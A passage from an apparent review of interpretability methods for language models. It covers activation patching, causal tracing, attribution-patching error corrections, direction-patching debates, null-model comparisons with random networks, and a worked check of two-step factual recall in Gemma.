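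The test has two weaknesses, because content can get around the blocked edge by moving in an earlier layer or by passing through a third token. Geva and colleagues block several layers at once to reduce the first problem, but content can still pass through a third token.

Blocking a token also changes the other attention weights, because they must still add up to one. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, blocking the second raises the others to 0.875 and 0.125. Blocking the first more than triples the others, to 0.67 and 0.33. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first token, which is usually an attention sink that receives a large weight, so part of the measured drop could come from this redistribution. Blocking an unrelated token with a similar weight would show how much.

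Each kind of test licenses a different claim:

| Test | A positive result supports | A null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a cell | The cell carries enough of the difference between the prompts to shift the output | The cell may be one of several that the model needs together |
| Break a cell | The output depends on the cell for these prompts | Another component may have compensated |
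| Block an attention edge | The output depends on direct reading between the two positions in those layers | The content may have moved in other layers or through another token |

Replacing the activation at a cell in a flow plot tests whether the model used that cell, and cutting attention along an edge tests whether information moved along it. How well we can identify what moved depends on how closely the two prompts match in everything except the concept being tested. A null result is informative only if the same test detects an effect elsewhere on the same prompts.

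### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published an influential set of patching heatmaps in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method they called causal tracing. Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the subject's starting vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

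Restoring one clean cell at a time produced two bright regions. One was at the top of the last column, as in any such heatmap. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the cell at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token.

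The MLP heatmap looks more precise than the test behind it. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer generally had negligible effects, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, and the value plotted at layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. The averages also hide exceptions. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not in the last word of the name.

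Zhang and Nanda re-examined the result in the same model with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The peak near layer 16 stood out clearly under noise but was hardly noticeable under token replacement. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. They say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, token replacement gave the more concentrated pattern.

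Zhang and Nanda worry that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. In clean runs, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement switched this attention to the other name, as it should, but noise left it divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully recovered the clean logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

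Restoring neighbouring layers together sharpens the peak further. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, using noise as Meng and colleagues had. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. This may be because restoring a whole group keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers. The layers may also do something together that none does alone. In either case, the result applies to the group as a whole, and Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first.

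The choice of measure can move the bright region to another column. When Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens, the MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important than the middle tokens by probability but less important by logit difference.

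Measuring effects by probability also hides changes when the probability is near zero, as it does in word grids. In one test, corruption had already reduced the correct name's probability to 3%, so the test missed a head known to make that name less likely.

The roles that Meng and colleagues proposed for attention and MLPs may not apply to newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than MLPs do at the subject's last token.

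### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well in the middle layers that causal tracing had highlighted, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

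Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit also used a noised subject.

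Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change can override the answer. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. This removes a common argument for the tracing heatmaps but does not show that they are wrong.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

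A complete patching heatmap for a 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model takes 960 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find how each activation affects the output. If a is an activation in the run to be patched, δ is the change that the patch would make and M is the output score, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

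Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each coordinate of a. This is a first-order approximation because it assumes the slope stays the same from a to a + δ. For example, if a has one coordinate and M(a) = a + a², the slope at a = 0 is 1. For δ = 2 the estimate is therefore 2, but the true change is 6.

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the next term of the expansion,

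½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. In the example, this term is 4, and adding it gives the exact answer.

The curvature depends on everything between the patched activation and the output, but earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

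They propose a reliability score that compares the missing term with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M · δ|)

In the example, R is 4/2, or 2, which suggests that the estimate is badly off. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

The researcher then corrects only the flagged components. Computing the product Hδ takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix. If δ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into K smaller steps and correct each one. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

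The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The name task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name task | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
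| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for most of the name tasks but removes almost none of the error in factual recall, the subject of the 2022 heatmaps. The factual prompts differed by a random word, which may have changed the activations too much for an approximation based on small changes.

The correction can improve a ranking without fully fixing it. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by actual patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction. Attribution patching is therefore useful for choosing which cells to test, but supporting a claim about a particular cell still requires actual patching.

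### Patching one direction

Replacing a whole cell changes everything that differs between the prompts. To test a single concept, researchers often patch only the projection onto a direction v of length one:

h → h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the corresponding vector from the other run. Swaps along lens directions are edits of a similar kind. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction.

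Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input x but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries x through. If x is 1 and we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with values from a run where x was 5, the hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Because the patch direction combines the first two units, the difference in the first unit between the runs makes the second nonzero. The output is therefore the same as if the patch had replaced the input with 5, even though the third unit is unchanged.

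Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They searched an MLP's hidden activations for the direction whose patch best transferred the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing all of the MLP's hidden activations strengthened the preference by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. If the rest of the direction had been carrying the information, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

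Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal check to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine route. Patching along that unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the part that the output weights can read changes it to 1.8. The check would therefore reject the correct route too. Wu and colleagues add that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure.

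Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference, arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

The counterexample shows that the removal check alone cannot settle whether a route is genuine or dormant. Checking whether the model could produce the patched vector doesn't settle it either. The small network only produces vectors of the form (x, 0, x), so it could produce neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), which results from patching through the third unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in this network the distinction between a genuine and a dormant route depends on the choice of coordinates.

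The comparison with the whole MLP makes the evidence from GPT-2 stronger. Replacing all of the MLP's activations did not weaken the preference, so the normal differences in those activations between the two prompts did not, taken together, carry the order of the names to the output. Two parts of the MLP could each carry the order and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be common. Without evidence of such cancellation, the result for the single direction shows only that a researcher can control the output by changing the MLP's activations along that direction. Patching the whole vector as well as the chosen direction takes little extra computation and can reveal other cases like this.

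Dormant routes may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style change to its weights. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route, even if the layer did not store the fact.

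## Comparing the plot with models that lack the mechanism

A heatmap can seem to locate a concept in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and co-authors, demonstrates this with the language model BERT. Méloux's team replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of each sentence's tokens and split the averages into principal components. They then drew a grid of layers by components and coloured each cell whose component correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative) at p < 0.05. Some cells met that threshold.

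The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

### What a statistical correction removes

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if no real relationship exists. At a threshold of 0.05, one cell in twenty passes by chance, so a grid of 12 layers and 50 components would have about 30 coloured cells even if nothing in it was related to sentiment. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of cells, which here gives about 0.00008. Méloux's team deliberately left the correction out, as the salmon study had, and do not expect the coloured cells to remain significant with it.

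Their second result is harder to dismiss. A simple probe trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance, so the relationship it found is real. A random network still gives "dreadful" the same starting vector every time, and its random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. The probe only has to learn which scrambled vectors turn up in negative reviews. It can therefore read sentiment from a network that was never trained, and a stricter threshold cannot separate this case from one in which training made sentiment readable.

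The same limit applies to more refined corrections. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. For each of 512 features from the small model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar built a synthetic "knockoff" with the same correlations to the other features but no link to sentiment labels. A feature counted as a discovery only if it was more strongly linked to sentiment than its knockoff, by a margin chosen to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. This left 129 features, of which about 13 should be false. The analysis included no random network, and a feature that responds to the word "dreadful" could pass the test in an untrained model too, so passing does not establish that the 129 features are genuine computational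 patterns, as Enkhbayar describes them.

### Ranking the trained model among its nulls

To find out what training contributed, a researcher runs the whole analysis again on B null models, which are networks or datasets without the supposed mechanism. If each run ends in one score, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the trained model itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. With 20 null models, it would rank first by chance one time in 21, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. With 100 null models, the smallest is 0.0099. If two of the 20 null models match the trained model's score, p is 3/21, or 0.14.

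Testing each cell of a 600-cell grid separately would take about 12,000 null models to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Ranking whole grids by a single score, such as the value of the brightest cell, takes fewer. It also accounts for the researcher having searched the whole grid for a bright cell, since each null model has the same chance to produce one somewhere.

Méloux's team tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the randomised networks, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks.

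The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the top layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model ended about 25 standard deviations above the null models, so its layers clearly do something with location. But a heatmap that compared each cell with guessing would have made the layers appear to produce information that was mostly already in the word vectors.

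The test measures only what the trained weights add, so a trained model that does no better than random networks may still contain the concept and use it. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the word vectors before any layer has run.

### Which null model fits which question

The meaning of a significant result depends on the null model. The first six null models in the table below come from the paper, which leaves most of the details to the researcher.

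| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture, tokenizer, text | Training contributed to the pattern |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | The above, plus what the word vectors contain | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block with new random weights | The rest of the model | The pattern depends on what that block learned |
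| Rotated activations | All lengths, and the angles between cells in a layer | The pattern depends on particular directions |
| Shuffled labels | All activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| Earlier checkpoint | Part of the training | The pattern developed later in training |
| Model trained on something else | Architecture and the effects of training in general | The pattern depends on this particular training |

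Some combinations of plot and null model cannot fail or cannot succeed. Suppose a researcher rotates every activation in a layer by the same random matrix Q and then recomputes the concept direction from the rotated vectors. The new direction is Qv, and

(Qv)·(Qh) = v·h

so the projection plot comes out identical. A plot of vector length does not change either. Rotation is informative for a logit lens, because the unembedding matrix does not rotate along with the stream. Replacing one block has a different drawback, because every later layer then receives input unlike anything it saw in training. Replacing an unrelated block at a similar depth shows how much of the damage is general.

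The scale of the random weights also matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of random network with trained Pythia models. One had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and the other had the model's weights from before training. The first kind resembled the trained model more closely on several measures, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. In a plot of growth with depth, a trained model would too easily show more growth than a null model with much smaller weights.

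A random network also differs from a trained one in so many ways that outperforming it rarely supports a specific claim. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small models with recordings of people's brains, uses random-weight models only to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. Its main question is whether the content of the training text matters, and for that it compares models trained on stories with models trained on code by the same procedure.

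### Earlier results on random networks

Probing researchers had met this problem years earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network the same and changed the task. In the original task, a probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be number 17. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to memorise the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on the control task.

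On ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the activations, because it could memorise far more of the random labels. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies (26.0 points against 31.4). A plot by layer would therefore peak in a different place depending on whether it showed accuracy or selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

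High accuracy on a control task can come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. That assumption fails because the labels depend on the word, which the activations contain.

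Saliency maps raise the same difficulty. They are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study which found that these maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

Heap and colleagues found something similar for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on real and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had a language model describe each feature, and scored how well the description predicted which tokens would activate it. The scores for the real and randomised models were often close, especially for the larger models. When they gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. Giving a token the same vector each time was apparently enough to produce features that a language model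 could describe.

One measurement, the variety of tokens a feature responded to, did separate the real models from the random ones. In the real models, this variety increased in higher layers, as one would expect if features there represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly, because the average quality of the descriptions doesn't reflect it.

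Researchers can randomise the analysis tool instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest on real activations. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single features that predict a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They did just as well at editing the model's behaviour through their features (0.73 against 0.72). The last comparison matters for flow plots because a successful edit is the usual evidence that a feature is real, and here edits worked about equally well with features that training had barely shaped.

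Other methods do much worse on random networks, as they should. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw coordinates of a model's vectors. After randomisation, its procedure recovered none of 175 features in a Qwen and a Gemma model, and 11 in Mistral 7B. Scores still stayed somewhat above chance, because similarities between the input word vectors persist through random layers.

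The same comparison can test flow diagrams. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) maps the connections between attention heads. The trained model's map has hub heads whose prominence varies with depth, while the random model's map is faint and uniform. Training therefore created the hubs, though this doesn't show what the model uses them for.

In almost any network, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, makes tokens seem to draw on the same sources in the same proportions. Suppose two tokens can attend to each other, and in every layer each gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to the other. Averaging with the residual connection changes these shares to 80% and 20%. After one layer, the two tokens' shares for either source therefore differ by 0.6. Each further layer multiplies this difference by 0.6, so it is 0.002 after twelve layers. *Interior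 interpretability with attention rollout* warns that such convergence alone is not evidence of learning. In its models, which predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, the trained and random versions differed in which sources received the most weight.

### When shuffled data are too easy to beat

Shuffling labels is the null model that takes the least computation, since the researcher can reuse the saved activations. But it assumes that the shuffled items are interchangeable, and in a grid of activations they usually are not.

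Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran into this problem with networks that solve physics equations. They tested whether features in the hidden layers tracked physical quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. For their null, they first tried shuffling a quantity's values across points in space and time. Every quantity they tried then passed at more than five standard deviations, because the test was detecting smoothness. Physical quantities vary smoothly, and so do the activations of almost any network that takes position and time as input. Two smooth maps often correlate by accident, but they hardly ever do once one of them is shuffled.

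They instead compared each network with 5 untrained networks and 15 that had learned other equations. Under this stricter test, the best single feature beat the 95th percentile of the null networks for 13 of 25 quantities, and a probe on the whole layer did so for 16. For heat flow, whose solution is a smooth bump, probes recovered the quantities almost perfectly from every network, trained or not. The trained network had solved that equation with an error of 0.1%, so it had certainly learned the solution, but the comparison could not detect this because the quantities were so easy to read from any network.

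Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions and their scoring rules before training networks on three new equations. All five predictions held, so positive results were still possible with the null-model comparison, which makes accidental ones less likely. In one case, a probe on the trained network explained 99.1% of the variance in a term of that network's equation, while the figure was below 14.9% for 95% of the null networks.

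The residual connection makes neighbouring cells in a transformer similar in much the same way. Suppose a grid has 40 layers and 50 tokens, and each column keeps the same value from bottom to top, so the 2,000 cells contain only 50 separate values. A researcher tests whether brighter cells tend to belong to names and finds a correlation of 0.15. Shuffling whole columns gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the result is unremarkable. Shuffling all the cells independently gives a standard deviation of about 0.022, which misleadingly puts 0.15 nearly seven standard deviations from zero.

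Shuffling columns still treats positions as interchangeable, although the first token is often an attention sink and later tokens can attend to more text. If positions correspond across prompts, the researcher can avoid this by exchanging labels only between cells at the same position in different prompts. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a control of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026). They trained probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into a run without such reasoning. They also kept all the vectors from each question together in either the training or the test data, because vectors from the same chain of reasoning strongly resemble each other. The probes could predict the outcome in all 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and in all but one with Qwen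 2.5 7B.

### A search pattern without the supposed cause

The best example of a well-matched null model is in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026), which examined latent reasoning models. These models work on a problem for several steps without writing any words, feeding the final-layer vector from each step back in as the next input. Earlier researchers had looked inside one such model, Coconut, as it followed links through a graph towards a target. Its early steps gave probability to several candidate nodes, and later steps concentrated it on nodes that led to the target. The researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time.

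Aswal and colleagues trained a control from the same starting model as Coconut, GPT-2 small, and on the same schedule, but gave it learned placeholder tokens, identical for every problem, in place of the fed-back vectors. The control produced the same search-like pattern as Coconut. A second variant kept the feedback but mixed up the stages of training, and its pattern was reversed, with probability on the right nodes starting high and falling. In these models, the pattern varied with the training schedule and did not require the feedback that was supposed to explain it.

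The control lacks feedback, so comparing Coconut with it refutes only the claim that feedback produces the pattern. Coconut may still perform search, because even the control's layers could explore the graph in parallel at the placeholder positions.

Whether the models need their latent steps is a separate question. Aswal and colleagues tested this by removing all the latent steps when they ran the models. The table gives the accuracy before and after removal, in per cent. CODI is a latent reasoning model that learns to compress written reasoning.

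| Model | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| No feedback, same schedule | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Feedback, mixed schedule | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |

Coconut solved the graph task equally well without the steps in which it had seemed to search. In arithmetic, it relied heavily on these steps, although no search-like pattern appeared. The strength of the pattern therefore poorly predicted how much the model needed the steps. The mixed-schedule model even improved at arithmetic without them, perhaps because its training kept returning to stages with more written reasoning, which it could use instead.

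The latent steps may have influenced the answer even if the score is unchanged without them, because another route may have taken over, as backup components do in patching experiments. Aswal and colleagues looked for weaker effects by amplifying the directions in the latent steps to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the graph task, this changed the answers of Coconut and the no-feedback control significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of its latent steps is a matter of degree.

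A second pattern appeared in CODI's latent steps on arithmetic problems. The logit lens decoded these steps into intermediate results from the written solution, which earlier work had taken as a sign of a hidden scratchpad. The lens found correct intermediate results more often in the no-feedback control than in CODI, yet the control solved far fewer problems. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3.2 1B, CODI's regular alternation between results and other tokens disappeared, but removing the latent steps still cut its accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. The larger model therefore depended on its latent steps even though the lens no longer showed the scratchpad in them.

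They also tested whether the latent steps followed a predictable path. For three of the four models on the graph task, no fitted rule predicted the next vector noticeably better than copying the previous one. A diagram of those steps would show a smooth path because the vectors barely changed.

The models are small, and each learned only one task, so the contrast between graphs and arithmetic may partly reflect separate training. The mixed-schedule results also differed between models. Without latent steps, the Llama version lost 2.3 points in arithmetic, while the GPT-2 version gained 8.3. Coconut's contrast between the two tasks held up better. In Llama, its graph accuracy stayed at 99.6%, while its arithmetic accuracy fell from 33.2% to 12.1%.

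### Objections to null models

Some researchers may object that such tests would stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees and exempts work that only generates hypotheses. A researcher who scans word grids for ideas loses little if most of the ideas turn out wrong. But the exemption is hard to apply to a published figure, because the grid that suggested an idea is often also used as the evidence for it.

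Another reply is that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. This has some support, since the search for features in raw coordinates mostly found none in random networks. But showing this required running the search on random networks. Many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting what a probe can memorise, are also in effect statistical controls.

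Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this correctly. A trained model may use the same structure. If a plot shows a word's identity persisting up a column in both networks, the plot is accurate for both, and the only mistake would be to present that persistence as something the model had learned.

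The deepest disagreement is about whether a mechanism has to be the only one that fits the evidence. The paper illustrates the problem with a network so small that everything in it is known. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, the output still equals X, so a diagram that routes everything through A passes the test. A diagram that routes everything through B also passes, and the two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help.

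In this case, a different kind of intervention distinguishes the diagrams. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1, which the diagram with only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the diagram with only A in the same way, leaving only the diagram with both nodes. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

Even very small trained networks have the same ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then checked every possible explanation of certain kinds. Many different parts of the network reproduced its output perfectly by themselves, and the computations of the units in a single part could be interpreted in several ways. The researchers also used interventions to test two incompatible algorithms,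 and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

Even if several explanations pass the tests, a realist can answer that the network still performs one definite computation. Méloux et al. accept this as a possible view, but reply that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Several explanations may serve equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. A path diagram can then correctly show one route while wrongly implying that it is the only one. They recommend reporting every explanation that passes the tests.

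## A worked check on two-step questions

A model can complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They concluded that the model takes both steps internally but also has a shortcut.

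Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tried the same prompt on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. Their tool draws a grid of decoded words and lets the user edit any cell and rerun the layers above it, so the user can interpret the grid and test that interpretation in the same picture.

### What the grid suggests

At the "Dallas" token, the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" in its top five words from layer 6, though "Dallas" stays first until layer 28. At the last token, "is", "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23 and ranks first at layer 25. "Austin" enters the top five there at layer 26 and ranks first from layer 31. The obvious reading is that the model computes "Texas" at the "Dallas" token, attention moves it to the last token, and the model uses it there to compute "Austin".

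Caution is needed in reading the same grid, since a state's name can evidently appear just because the sentence is about states. At "containing", the lens's top word is "Maryland", "Florida" or "Arizona" in nearly all the upper layers. That token comes before "Dallas", so its column cannot hold any information about the city. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also tracked a wrong state for each question, taken from another question in the set. The wrong state never entered the top five at the city token, and at the last token it entered in at most 16% of questions at any layer.

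The researchers wrote 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. Questions in the second set ask for the capital of a country. Gemma correctly answered only 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others. In most of its errors, it gave the answer to the first step, such as "Florida" for Tampa. The results below cover only the questions it got right.

At the city token in the U.S. questions, the state entered the Jacobian lens's top five at a median of layer 7, and the logit lens's top five only at layer 22. At the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases. But in 77% of the world questions, the capital appeared at the last token at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it might if the model had memorised the link from city to capital.

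However, the order in which words appear is weak evidence of the order of computation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded cells from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. On four-step questions, Llama's final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate step was decodable at the subject only from layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-step questions, so the result does not directly undermine the Dallas reading.

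### Swapping Texas for California

To test the reading, Zahedi and colleagues changed the word in the cell and left the rest of it alone. If d(o) and d(n) are the lens's directions for the old and new words, each scaled to length one, the edited cell is

h′ = h − (h·d(o)) d(o) + s · |h·d(o)| · d(n)

The second term removes the old word, and the third adds s times as much of the new one. Suppose a cell extends 2 units along the direction for "Texas". With s = 4, the value used for the two-step questions, the edit removes those 2 units and adds 8 units along the direction for "California".

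The edit therefore adds much more along "California" than it removes along "Texas". If the two directions had a cosine of 0.3, the 8 new units would put 2.4 units back along "Texas", slightly more than the edit removed. "California" would still dominate, but "Texas" would remain present.

On the Dallas prompt, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 92%. After the swap at "Dallas" in layer 21, it gave "Sacramento" 89%. The table shows how often each edit produced the capital of the new state or country.

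| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city instead, such as Dallas for Oakland | 65% | 85% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The U.S. figure comes from 40 pairs of states and has a 95% interval of 82% to 100%. The pairs reuse the same 25 questions, so they provide less independent evidence than 40 separate questions would.

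The random-direction control is easy to pass, because a meaningless edit is unlikely to make the model name one particular capital. The control shows that the model does not give that answer after just any disturbance. The logit-lens row is more informative, because those edits involve the same two words but work much less often.

Zahedi and colleagues also replaced the whole cell at "Dallas" with the cell at "Oakland" from a matching prompt. This copy includes everything the model computed about the other city at that point, so it sets a ceiling on what a swap in one cell can achieve, and the earlier swap reached that ceiling. The copy also eases the worry that an edit along one direction activates a dormant route, because the answer still changes when the new vector is one the model really produces.

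The copy alone can't show that the state matters, because it replaces the city too. Swapping the city directly succeeds less often, so Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the state is the variable the model uses. Their conclusion assumes that the lens's directions are as accurate for cities as for states.

### The handoff

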